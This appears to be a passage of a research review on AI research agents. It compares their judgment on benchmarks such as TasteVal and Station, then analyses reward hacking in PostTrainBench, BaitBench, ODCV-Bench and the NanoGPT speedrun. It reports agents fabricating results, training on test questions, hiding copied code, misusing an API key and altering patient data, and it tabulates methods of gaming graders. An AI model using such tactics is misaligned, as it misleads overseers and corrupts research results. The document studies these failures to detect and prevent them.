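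According to Kirgis and colleagues, MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark of 201 research topics taken from workshops, used AI reviewers to score individual stages of the work as well as the complete papers. Like conference review, scoring only the paper can miss overclaiming, because the evidence against a claim is usually in the run's files.

The agents in the shadow evaluations were more honest than these results suggest. They began with attractive claims and gave them up when the experiments failed. Their subagents made up or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught every case. That check is relatively easy because the agent can compare a number with a log. The TabPFN agent also generalized unjustifiably from a few failed signals, and this error, which did not appear in any log, remained in the final paper.

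Newer models make similar mistakes. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to test other models. It limited their output to so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

### Evidence of good judgment

The strongest evidence on the other side is from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which separates judgment from programming by splitting the work between two agents. The model under test acts as the Researcher, which decides what experiments to run and interprets the results but never writes code. A fixed Coder, Opus 4.8, carries out the experiments. The eight tasks are in AI development, such as selecting training data, and each run has 40 hours on one H100 GPU. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the Researcher's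 job with the same Coder and budget. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

The result is a compute multiplier. If the best expert reaches a certain score after 40 GPU-hours and the model reaches it after 20, the multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results vary greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one of the tasks, so its multiplier is based on seven.

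Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months, so the recent acceleration is in how fast they reach a good result.

In TasteVal, the strongest experts began by measuring how much a score varies between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also put several training runs into one experiment and seldom cancelled one midway, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

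Jaffe and Sherburn partly changed such habits through the scaffold, which required Opus 5.0 to keep writing during an experiment until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. The model began to predict results in advance and to write down conditions for stopping an experiment. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, although the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, which would mean no effect.

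The team classified 540 model submissions and found no component that was new to the literature. Most submissions tuned a known recipe or combined known parts. The human experts' submissions contained no new components either, so the result isn't clear evidence of a limit in the models. These tasks apparently reward choosing well among known ideas.

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) tested agents without a score to guide them. In its system, Station, six agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 choose their own directions, run experiments and publish findings for each other to read. For each of three recent ICLR conference papers, the agents received the question and the experimental set-up but not the findings, and they had no internet access. Du and Chung had divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts beforehand, and Station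 recovered 62.7% of these parts on average. Given the same total time for experiments, OpenAI's multi-agent version of Codex recovered 15.4%, and AI Scientist-v2 recovered between 14.4% and 20.6%, depending on its model.

Station keeps agents on difficult questions in two ways. A supervising agent makes each of the others commit to a research direction for a minimum period and rarely allows a change. Every 50 rounds, the agents must also stop and consider, often from a human researcher's point of view, whether their work is new and important. Removing both measures lowered recovery on one task from 75.8% to 57.9%. Codex recovered only 6.1% on that task, so most of Station's lead must come from something else, perhaps the mix of models or the shared library of findings.

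The agents in the shadow evaluations dropped their most ambitious ideas within hours. The commitment rule might have kept them working on those ideas for longer, though it may seem unsuited to agents that cannot leave a dead end. The rule would not help an agent judge which ideas deserve the time. Station's agents still put a lot of effort into directions that human researchers found uninteresting, and they often missed findings that built on earlier ones. They did worst, at 41.9%, on the task where they had to train their own networks rather than study a finished one.

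In all of these studies, people supplied the question or at least the starting puzzle. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) directly tests the choice between questions, though only for AI safety. Its benchmark has 92 pairs of research proposals, and the model has to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Fable 5 was right 60% of the time, and the estimate for experienced researchers is 77%. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so Fable 5 may have done barely better than chance. However, the researchers had an advantage because they discussed their disagreements before settling on a preference, and the benchmark includes only judgments they felt strongly about. Before these two steps, other researchers agreed with the preferences only 53% of the time. This low agreement makes it hard to say how far behind experts a model is.

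### Epoch AI's test, and why the results differ

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work. In the October round, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, and Hong and colleagues judged that every piece of work would have needed revision or been rejected. They had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, so the lack of any success is partly a result of which tasks were left.

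Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a second round, from November. Again, none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a serious handicap for self-checking, because an agent that already thinks its draft is better has little reason to improve it.

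| Test | Models | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirgis and colleagues | Opus 4.8 | A paper fit for a leading conference | 2/6 and 1/6 |
| Du and Chung | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 together | Share of a paper's findings recovered | 62.7% |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Opus 5.5 | GPU time needed to match the best expert | 2.3 times as efficient |
| Hong | Fable 5.2 | All requirements for an employee's work | 82% on average, no task passed |

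Newer models are part of the explanation. Opus 4.8, which wrote the two rejected papers, had a multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal, well behind Opus 5.5. But Station did fairly well with models from about the same period as Opus 4.8, and Fable 5.2 fell short at Epoch although it is among the strongest public models.

The standards differ at least as much. Du and Chung give credit for each finding recovered and deduct nothing for weak or trivial claims elsewhere in an 8,000-word report. A conference reviewer would count such claims against a paper, and can reject an otherwise sound one over a single unsupported central claim. Epoch's results show the same effect within a single test, where work that meets 82% of the requirements scores high but still has to go back for revision. TasteVal compares a model with an expert who has 40 GPU-hours, while the graders in the shadow evaluations had spent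 months on their questions.

The agents also had different decisions to make. TasteVal fixes the question and the standard of evidence, so the Researcher chooses only the next experiment. It sees a score on validation data after each experiment, so it never has to work out for itself whether it is making progress. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to judge their own progress, and they failed at it.

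Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score and the validation data in four of their tasks to test how much the score matters. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. In almost every run, both models built their own test sets to try to replace the missing score. Opus 5.0 often used public data that matched its guess about the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and results on that part often predicted the real score poorly. The experts had the score throughout, so the comparison with them puts the models at a disadvantage, and it is unknown how much worse the experts would have done without it.

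## Reward hacking and how it differs from honest error

In the shadow evaluations, the agents had no score and could not tell whether their work was any good. A score gives agents that feedback, but they can often raise it without doing the work. Li and colleagues define a run as containing reward hacking if the agent obtains its reward "by subverting the measurement rather than by accomplishing the task". Trying many ideas, starting from a pretrained model or saving computing time is legitimate as long as the agent still does the real task.

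The score alone cannot reveal a hack. When a run ends, the verifier V computes the reward, R = V(env_T), from the machine's final state, env_T, without considering the steps that led to it. Suppose one agent trains a model on good data it collected, and another copies the test questions into its training set. If both models answer 80% of the test questions correctly, both agents receive the same score. A perfect score might make someone suspicious, but a modest hack looks like ordinary progress, and only the trajectory shows how the agent got its result.

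### Eight kinds of hack

Li and colleagues sorted research hacks into eight categories when they built HackBench, a test of how well AI monitors find hacks in long trajectories. The examples come from runs on ResearchGym and AutoLab, two collections of machine learning tasks.

| Category | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Makes up results or duplicates them | Writes result files that report a perfect retrieval score |
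| Grader hijack | Changes the evaluation code or something it depends on | Edits the grader to keep the best random seed instead of the average |
| Label leakage | Uses held-out data to train, choose or predict | Adds the test set to the training data, with up to ten copies |
| Omission | Leaves bad outcomes out of the reported total | Reports the best checkpoint when the task asks for the final one |
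| Synthetic substitution | Replaces the data, model or evaluation with an easier one | Swaps the required evaluation model for a smaller one |
| Skipping the work | Submits something trivial or recycled | Presents stored predictions from older methods as a new method |
| Overfitting | Exploits known properties of the test data | Forces its predictions to match the known balance of classes in the test set |
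| Measurement exploit | Exploits exactly what the scoring function measures | Returns dummy text during a speed test, which raises the speed from 844 to 1,238 tokens per second |

The last two depend on how a particular task is scored, while the other six can occur in almost any task. In this list, "overfitting" has the narrower meaning that the agent uses something it knows about the test. The word usually describes a model learning chance patterns in its training data, which is a common and honest error.

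The table shows what can happen but gives little indication of how often. In preliminary experiments, Li and colleagues found that agents rarely hacked when the instructions explicitly forbade it. The hacks that arose naturally also fell into only a few types, such as fabrication and hand-picked random seeds. The team therefore had a model insert hacks into honest runs, which produced 128 of HackBench's 169 trajectories.

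### PostTrainBench

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, reported in 2025 that some frontier models, especially OpenAI's o3, hacked RE-Bench unusually often. The worst-affected task was to make a fine-tuning script run faster while producing nearly the same model weights, and METR found hacking in almost every run. The task was probably so easy to exploit because checking the final weights and the elapsed time cannot confirm that any training took place.

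Those models are long out of date. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) provides a fuller and more recent record of cheating in research tasks. It tested agents on post-training, the stage of development that turns a base model, which merely continues text, into a useful assistant. Each run paired one of four small base models with one of seven benchmarks, for 28 pairings in all, and the agent had to raise the model's score on that benchmark. The agent had ten hours on one H100 GPU and internet access, but no starter code or training data.

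The only rules were that the agent could not train on the benchmark's test data, change the evaluation code, or fine-tune any model other than the one provided. An AI judge examined the code and data from each run. If it found cheating, the run received the score of the untrained base model.

Opus 4.6 in Claude Code did best, averaging 23.2%. The base models averaged 7.5%, and the official versions post-trained by their developers averaged 51.1%. The later conference version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9% for the best agent. Part of the agents' gain came from teaching the models to format their answers, since base models often give the right answer in the wrong format. Showing the base models a few worked examples, without any training, raised their average to 18.1%.

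The judge's penalty matters greatly for this ranking. Each benchmark's weight in the average is proportional to 1 / (official score − base score), so a benchmark counts for more if official post-training improves its score less. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, gets about 22% of the total weight. Without the penalty, an agent that only made all four models memorise GPQA's answers would score about 28%, well above Opus 4.6.

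MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times in its training data, and it wrote in a code comment that the purpose was "to overfit to GPQA". Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 were less direct and wrote test questions into their scripts as if they were synthetic examples. In one case, Opus 4.6 renamed the functions in copied problems but left the logic and test cases identical, which Rank and colleagues interpret as an attempt to hide the copying.

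Opus 4.6 also looked up which questions a model had failed on BFCL, a test of whether models can call software functions correctly, and generated training data for those failures. This was a violation only because the failures came from the test itself. Doing the same with a separate set of practice questions would be ordinary error analysis.

After several attempts at fine-tuning produced garbage, Kimi K2.5 replaced the model with the version of Qwen3-1.7B that Qwen's developer had already post-trained, and submitted that. It openly explained why in a note in its script.

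In the remaining case, an agent misused an API key, a code that gives access to a paid service. The agents had the key because some of the benchmarks need an OpenAI model as grader, and they were told to use it only for the evaluation script. GPT-5.1 Codex Max acknowledged this restriction about two and a half hours into one run. It then spent hours on training attempts that produced garbled text, and at around hour seven it used the key to generate training data. Rank and colleagues think the instruction had probably dropped out of the agent's context window by then. If so, the agent broke a rule it could no longer see, which is a failure of robustness as much as of alignment.

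### How much cheating the judge found

Rank and colleagues counted 23 flags for contaminated data, spread over five agents, in the last group they tested. Opus 4.6 had 12 of the flags in 84 runs, including 8 in its 12 runs on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. If each of those 8 flags belongs to a different run, it cheated in two-thirds of its HumanEval runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no flags.

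Rank and colleagues worry that the best agent, Opus 4.6, was also the most frequent offender, and suggest that more capable agents are better at finding things to exploit. The flag rates don't really support this. Opus 4.6 was flagged in 14% of its runs, but it attempted every pairing three times and Kimi K2.5 only once, so it had three times as many chances to be caught. Kimi K2.5 cheated on four different benchmarks, which implies at least 4 flags in 28 runs, or at least 14%, and its average score was only 10.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second overall, with 21.6%, and had no flags. The methods do seem to get subtler as ability grows, though a few examples from one model are thin evidence even for that.

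Scores varied widely between runs on some benchmarks. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 30.8% on BFCL with a standard deviation of 50.8 points. Three scores of 1.5%, 1.5% and 89.5% would give these numbers, and 1.5% is the score of the untrained models. The spread probably comes from a mix of excellent runs and runs that either failed or had scores the judge rejected.

This agent often trained on BFCL's test questions. It also produced the study's most striking success, a version of Google's Gemma-3-4B that scored 89% on BFCL, compared with 67% for Google's own post-trained version. The judge evidently passed that run, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can miss things, so the agent's record score deserves an extra check on new questions.

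According to Li and colleagues, the PostTrainBench team re-audited its leaderboard in July 2026 because agents had built training data around held-out questions, trained on the outputs of outside models, and submitted ready-made models. The last two had already appeared in some form in the original study, despite the rules and the judge.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Most of the cheating in PostTrainBench broke a written rule, but a contest of pure speed produces less obvious cases. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public project in which people try to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Since May 2024, they have reduced the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR (2026) gave six models the 78th record, which stood at 85.56 seconds, and let each spend up to five days and $10,000 trying to beat it.

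In early versions of the task, agents tried to cheat on the measurements. METR responded by splitting the code so that the agent could edit only the model and its training loop, while protected files ran the clock and calculated the loss. A check also made sure that the model was untrained when the clock started.

These measures stopped the crude tricks, but the agents' own logs still overstated their progress. Training times vary a little from run to run, so the fastest of many attempts was fast partly by luck. For every solution with reported progress, METR repeated the run more than 40 times. The gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared. Opus 4.8's real improvement was about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5's was about 1%.

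METR then asked the speedrun's maintainer which changes would be acceptable as contributions:

| Change | Estimated gain | Maintainer's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 shortened the training schedule and gave more of it to the final stage | 0.6–0.8% | Good |
| GPT-5.5 rebuilt the code that loads the training data | 0.4% | Good |
| GPT-5.5 froze some small parameters for the last 40 or so steps | 0.1–0.2% | Acceptable, but less general |
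| Opus 4.8 trained past the planned end until the loss reached the target | 0.55% | Rejected as brittle |
| GPT-5.5 stopped updating large parts of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target | 0.5% | Rejected as brittle |

The maintainer estimated that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's would be worth keeping. METR calls the rejected changes a special case of reward hacking. The maintainer was less critical and considered some of the underlying techniques, such as freezing parameters late in training, quite reasonable. The maintainer's objection was that the agents had fitted them too closely to the exact target.

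### Four questions for telling them apart

A high score can be the result of a trick, a mistake or luck, and an agent can also achieve a real improvement by forbidden means. Four questions help to distinguish these cases:

- Had anyone stated a rule against what the agent did?
- Did the agent show that it knew about the rule or the fault?
- Did its report mislead the reader?
- Does the gain survive on fresh data?

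An agent "knew" a fact if its reasoning, code or comments contain that fact, as when GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote down the restriction on the API key. This definition does not require any theory of what goes on inside the model.

A reward hacker exploits the measurement, and often its own notes show that it knew it was doing so. An agent that makes an honest error shows no such knowledge, and its report matches what it had reason to believe, but the gain usually shrinks or disappears on fresh data. Legitimate optimization breaks no rule, and its gain holds up. A saboteur also knows what it is doing and usually misreports it, but it is trying to make the work worse. For example, it might quietly weaken an experiment so that a promising method appears to fail. Sabotage may produce no gain to test, so someone who looks only for inflated scores will miss it.

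Several of the cases above look different once these questions are asked of each:

| Case | Rule against it | Sign that the agent knew | Misleading record | Gain to expect on fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max trains on BFCL test questions in a file labelled "train" | Yes | None | None noted | Some, because the questions also teach the answer format |
| MiniMax M2.5 repeats the GPQA questions ten times | Yes | A comment in its code | None noted | Little |
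| Opus 4.6 renames functions in copied problems | Yes | The renaming itself | Yes | Little |
| Kimi K2.5 submits a ready-made model | Yes | A note in its script | No, the note admits it | Most of it |
| GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 log speedups that are only noise | No | None | Not deliberately | None, as METR's reruns showed |

The BFCL case shows why the agent's knowledge matters. The dataset's public copy has a part named "train" that contains the evaluation questions, which GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to notice. Rank and colleagues count these runs as reward hacking because they define the term broadly, as any way of raising the score without really improving the model, regardless of intent. This is sensible for a leaderboard, where a contaminated score is worthless. But someone deciding whether to trust the agent with other work needs to know that it probably made a careless mistake. Better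 labelling would prevent that mistake but would not stop an agent from copying test questions and renaming the functions.

Testing on fresh data is the most objective of the four checks and the only one that doesn't require reading the trajectory, but it detects only false gains. Kimi K2.5's ready-made model would do well on new questions because Qwen's developers had trained it properly. It may be fine as a product, but it doesn't show whether an agent can post-train a model.

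It is similarly hard to tell cheating from honest error when people enter AI contests. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, lists two incidents involving OB-1, an agent made by the company OpenBlock. In one, the developers had changed the time limits. They said they had not known that this was cheating, and resubmitted soon afterwards. In the other, the agent's program contained encrypted solutions to the tasks. The benchmark's maintainers removed the entry, and the developers apologised publicly. Nobody encrypts solutions by accident, so we can infer that the developers knew they were cheating in the second incident even without a confession. The changed time limits could have been either an oversight or a trick, and outsiders have little besides the developers' word to tell them which.

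### Seeds, leaks and stopping at the target

Reporting the best random seed is sometimes fine and sometimes a hack. Suppose ten training runs differ only in their seed and average 70% accuracy, with a standard deviation of two points. The best of the ten will typically reach about 73%. An agent that reports "73%, the best of ten seeds" has told the truth. If the task asked for the average and the agent reports 73% without comment, the report is misleading, and the hack falls under omission in Li and colleagues' list. If the agent edits the grader to keep only the best seed, it has hijacked the grader.

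The user can measure how much of the three points is real by testing on fresh data. Some seeds produce better models, and a user who only wants one good model loses nothing if the agent picks the best on validation data and then measures it once on a separate test set. But this selection would mislead a researcher comparing two methods, because the worse method could look better if it got ten attempts and the other got only one.

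Data leakage is harder to judge because people often cause it without noticing. Prasad and colleagues describe three routes by which information about the test can reach a model. Related samples may end up in both the training and the test data. Test samples may be near-copies of training samples, which a search for identical text won't detect. Someone may also query the same test set so many times that their choices adapt to it. According to a survey they cite, the first route is among the most common kinds of leakage in published science. It has also turned up in winning competition entries.

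An agent can contaminate its training data by mistake when it downloads a dataset. Opus 4.6 trained on a public collection of coding questions that includes problems derived from HumanEval. The judge reasonably counted this as contamination, but many human engineers have probably used that collection without knowing what was in it, so it would be unfair to call it cheating on this evidence alone. Opus 4.6 also copied HumanEval problems elsewhere, which makes the innocent explanation less convincing but does not rule it out.

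Information can also leak through the model's memory. METR first started some runs from an older speedrun record, set in November 2024. Opus 4.7 said it would "apply known speedrun improvements" and used ideas that people had contributed after that date. It hid nothing and broke no stated rule, and the speedups could be real and useful to someone who wanted faster training. The fault was in the test's starting point rather than the agent's conduct. METR wanted to know whether agents could find new improvements, which these runs could not show, so it left them out of its main results.

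An AI scientist system can commit any of the four faults that Luo and colleagues looked for, which include leakage, knowingly or unknowingly. An agent might choose an easy benchmark because it is the most popular one or because its method failed on harder ones. It might report overall accuracy out of habit, or because accuracy hides the fact that the model never recognises a rare disease. It might pick the best of twenty variants by test score without realising that this inflates the winner's score, or despite having just written in its notes that it shouldn't. The finished paper can look the same either way. The logs help only if the agent recorded its reasons, and even a full log can't prove that an agent was unaware of something it never mentioned.

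Stopping at the target, as in the speedrun, is also a difficult case, because it is unclear whether the agents did anything wrong. The contest rewards reaching a loss of 3.28 quickly, so by its own standard, training beyond that point is wasted time. No rule seems to have forbidden either of the rejected changes, and the agents described them plainly enough for METR and the maintainer to assess them. This looks more like legitimate optimization of a narrow goal than cheating.

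The speedrun exists to find better ways of training models, and some of its inventions have spread well beyond it, including the now widely used Muon optimizer. A rule that freezes most of a network when its loss comes within 0.001 of one particular number does not help anyone training a different model. Such a speedup may hold on every rerun of the original contest and still disappear elsewhere, so "fresh data" should include a new target or a new model as well as new test questions. By that standard, the rejected changes are probably brittle optimization rather than dishonesty. An agent that knew the purpose of the contest and chose such changes anyway would be closer to reward hacking, but the maintainer's verdicts do not depend on what the agent knew.

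### Are badly built tests to blame?

One could object that the tests are to blame for all of this. If a benchmark leaves its answers on the internet and gives the agent a web browser, a good score may reflect the benchmark's flaws more than the agent's character. Much evidence supports this objection. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) presents BenchJack, a system that automatically searches agent benchmarks for design flaws and builds working exploits to measure their severity. It found 219 flaws of eight types in ten benchmarks, according to *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), which also lists the results of similar audits. One of those audits found that 323 of 1,968 command-line tasks, about one in six, were hackable.

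Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, and found this flaw in at least 59.4% of them. It later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in the successor, SWE-Bench Pro, were broken. An honest agent that solves such a task correctly will fail, because only a solution fitted to the test's quirks will pass. Some apparent reward hacking on these benchmarks may therefore be an agent's response to a task that no honest solution can pass.

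Better tests reduce hacking. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), which trained two models by reinforcement learning, first had an AI agent repeatedly attack the training tasks so that weak ones could be repaired. During training, an AI grader reset the reward to zero for every confirmed hack. The share of runs with confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout, though the real share could be higher because the grader can only confirm hacks it detects. According to the paper, auditing continued because a model may discover new shortcuts as it learns.

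However, a flaw in a test explains only why a hack succeeds, not why an agent uses it after being told not to. Opus 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 had an explicit rule against training on test data, and the agents in PostTrainBench generally showed that they understood it. In one run, Claude noticed that a ready-made model would do well, reread the instructions, and went back to the base model it was supposed to use. Kimi K2.5, which could exploit the test just as easily, used a ready-made model. BenchJack counts exploits that an auditor built on purpose, so its count indicates what an agent could do, not what agents actually do.

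Real research is also badly measured, often worse than a benchmark. Benchmark designers spend months on their scoring, and other teams then search it for flaws. A researcher who leaves an agent to improve a metric overnight has usually written the evaluation script in an afternoon. Its data may contain duplicates, its metric will only approximate what the researcher wants, and nobody will audit it. An agent that behaves well only when the evaluation has no flaws would therefore be of limited use for research. A more realistic requirement is that the agent report any flaw it finds, or at least not base its result on it.

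Explicit rules against reward hacking seem to reduce it, but not reliably. Li and colleagues rarely saw hacks when the instructions prohibited them. In PostTrainBench, the written restriction on the API key made unauthorised use much less common, but one agent still violated it after hours of failed training. The rule was one line in an evaluation script, and a long run can push it out of an agent's context. A limit on what the key could be used for would not have depended on the agent remembering the rule.

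## Measuring how often agents take an available shortcut

The flags in PostTrainBench show how agents cheated, but not how readily they cheat, because nobody knows how many runs offered an easy shortcut that the agent didn't take. Test designers can solve this problem by planting a shortcut. They build a task in which cheating is possible but unnecessary and leaves a trace they can recognise, then run many agents and count how many cheat.

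*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants hacks in real command-line tasks so that a program can detect their use without a human or AI judge. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) planted a very simple shortcut by giving models a batch of small tasks and leaving the file for one of them empty. The models had information showing that the checker would look only for an answer in the right format. The honest response was to report the empty file, but in one run Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking code and then wrote a summary of an article that did not exist.

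Such tests measure how often an agent cheats when it has the chance. Predicting how often it would cheat in ordinary work also requires knowing how often such chances arise.

### BaitBench's lookup task

In BaitBench's task with recurring users, whose past answers an agent can look up, Prasad and colleagues generated every target from one formula:

target = signal + entity offset + noise

The signal is a weighted sum of the row's 50 measurements, with the same weights for every row, so an agent can learn them. An entity is the user or device that a row belongs to, and its offset is a fixed number unrelated to the measurements. The noise differs from row to row. Signal and offset each account for about 40% of the variance in the targets, and noise for the remaining 20%. Each entity in the training data has four rows there and one in the public test, all with nearly the same measurements. The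 held-out data contains only new entities.

Suppose a user has a signal of 3 and an offset of 5, with four training targets of 7, 9, 8 and 8 and a public test target of 7.5. An agent that averages the user's past targets predicts 8 and is off by 0.5. An agent that has learned the weights perfectly predicts 3 and is off by 4.5. For a new user with a signal of −6, an offset of 2 and a target of −4, the agent that learned the weights predicts −6 and is off by 2. The averaging agent has no past targets for this user, so it can only guess the overall average of about 0 and is off by 4.

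The same calculation works for the whole dataset. The task's metric is the root mean squared error (RMSE), roughly the typical size of a miss. If the variance of the targets is 100, the signal and the offset contribute 40 each and the noise contributes 20. Learning the signal leaves the offset and the noise, for an error of √(40 + 20), or 7.7. Averaging four past targets leaves the noise in the new row and the noise in the average, which has a quarter of the variance, for an error of √(20 + 5), or 5.

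| Method | Error on the public test | Error on new entities |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the signal | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Look up past targets | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Learn the signal and look up the offset | 5.0 | 7.7 |

These are ideal values, but they show why using the lookup raises the public score. The public score also can't be used to distinguish the second method, which is useless for new entities, from the third, which works as well on them as honest learning.

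BaitBench's other two tasks contain different shortcuts. The near-duplicate task has no user labels, but each public test row has four near-copies in the training data with exactly the same target. An agent that copies the target of the most similar training row makes no errors on the public test but gains nothing on held-out rows, which have no copies. In the no-signal task, the labels are coin flips. An honest method can beat 50% accuracy only by luck, so the agent should report that there is nothing to learn.

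### How often seven agents took the shortcut

Each agent had 180 runs, ten for each combination of the three tasks, three dataset sizes and two versions of the instructions. One version was basic, and the other added a "validity rule" against shortcuts. Two AI judges, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, examined the code, the log and the public and held-out scores of every run. On average, they classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking.

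| Agent | Basic instructions | With the validity rule | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 50.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% | 20.8% |

The margin of error for each agent's overall rate is six or seven percentage points. Kimi K2.5's low rate is misleading because it logged no experiments in 99 of its 178 judged runs. The judges found hacking in 46.8% of the other 79 runs.

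Hacking rates differed even more between tasks: 82.5% with recurring users, 72.5% with near-duplicates and 16.3% with coin-flip labels. The agents could open a file containing the test labels but were instructed not to use it. On the coin-flip task, they frequently read the labels anyway and used them to compare models. The 16.3% figure leaves out much of this rule-breaking because the judges counted it as hacking only if the final solution benefited from it.

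Solutions that the judges labeled as hacked had larger gaps between their public and held-out scores. In the two tasks with numerical targets, the error of a typical hacked solution was 1.005 higher on held-out data, compared with 0.012 for the rest. In the coin-flip task, hacked solutions typically lost 25 percentage points of accuracy, while the others lost half a point. These gaps don't independently confirm the verdicts, because the judges saw both scores. GLM-5.2, a third judge from a different developer, gave a similar overall hacking rate of 59.5%. Prasad and colleagues also had people label 31 mostly difficult cases. The human label matched the two main judges' verdict in 18 of the 23 cases where the judges agreed and the human label was clear.

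Some of these hacks may have been honest mistakes. The judges had instructions to count a solution with clean code as reward hacking if its score collapsed on held-out data in the way the shortcut would cause. Both judges found hacking in 681 runs, but at least one of them saw the exploit directly in the submitted code in only 409 of those runs.

An agent can easily overfit by accident on the smallest datasets. With 100 rows, there are only 20 entities, and a linear model has 50 weights. Ordinary regression can therefore match every entity's average target, including the offset, even if the agent didn't intend to look it up. The hacking rate was highest on these datasets, at 70.7%, compared with 47.9% at 100,000 rows. But on the recurring-users task the rate did not fall as the data grew, so accidental overfitting cannot explain most of the hacking there.

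### Recognising a problem and going ahead

Another AI judge read what the agents had written in those 681 runs. Prasad and colleagues report that 92.4% of the runs contained some awareness of the problem. That figure includes the 33.0% in which the agent only made general remarks about overfitting or generalisation. In 42.7%, the agent identified the shortcut but presented it as a good method, which may mean that it saw nothing wrong with it. In 16.6%, the agent explicitly questioned whether the method was valid and submitted it anyway, which is the clearest evidence that agents knowingly exploited the data. Such cases made up 34.7% of Sonnet 4.6's hacked runs, the highest share of any model, but only 1.1% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

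*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) found a larger gap between what models recognise as wrong and what they do. Its test, ODCV-Bench, has since been updated with newer models. Each of the 40 scenarios gives an agent a performance target and rules that make the target hard to reach. In one, the agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify. The other 25 have a lab value of 10.5, just over the limit of 10. MiniMax M2.7 treated these values as probable typing errors, overwrote all 25 and reported that it had corrected the data.

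A panel of AI judges looked for deliberate violations like this one. Among 12 models, the share of runs with a violation ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Li, Fung and colleagues then asked each model to judge its own runs, without the pressure of the task. Of the 298 runs that the panel had marked as violations, the models rated 247 as unethical. The share for each model ranged from 60.9% for gpt-oss-20b to 95.7% for Qwen3.6-Max-Preview.

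These numbers are higher than BaitBench's 16.6%, but they are weaker evidence of what the agent knew at the time. The model judging misconduct is given a finished record and a scoring guide that specifies what to look for, while the agent may never have considered the question during the task. BaitBench's evidence is more direct because it comes from the run itself, although it misses any doubts the agent did not write down.

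ODCV-Bench also shows how strongly the setting can affect behaviour. In two of its scenarios, the agent analyses experimental data, checks whether the results reach a statistical threshold and writes a report. The models committed violations in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission, and in 4.5% when it was for a research grant renewal. Each scenario had only about two dozen runs, and the scenarios are not identical, but the difference is too large to be chance. The same agents could therefore report a disappointing result honestly, but whether they did so depended on details that should not matter.

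### Whether instructions help

Under BaitBench's validity rule, a better score did not count as success if it seemed to depend on leakage, duplication, entity overlap or a similar shortcut. Agents were to discard such a result and report the problem. The rule reduced the average hacking rate by only 6.2 percentage points, from 60.2% to 54.0%. Much of the reduction came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24.4 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose by 8.3 points, though this could be chance.

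The rule had a larger effect on what the agents wrote. Prasad and colleagues compared matched pairs of runs in which the agent hacked both with and without the rule. The agent openly questioned its method in 9.7% of the runs without the rule and 26.5% of the runs with it. These agents followed part of the rule by admitting the problem, but they still submitted the solution. The admission is useful to a person who reads the report, but not to a program that reads only the score.

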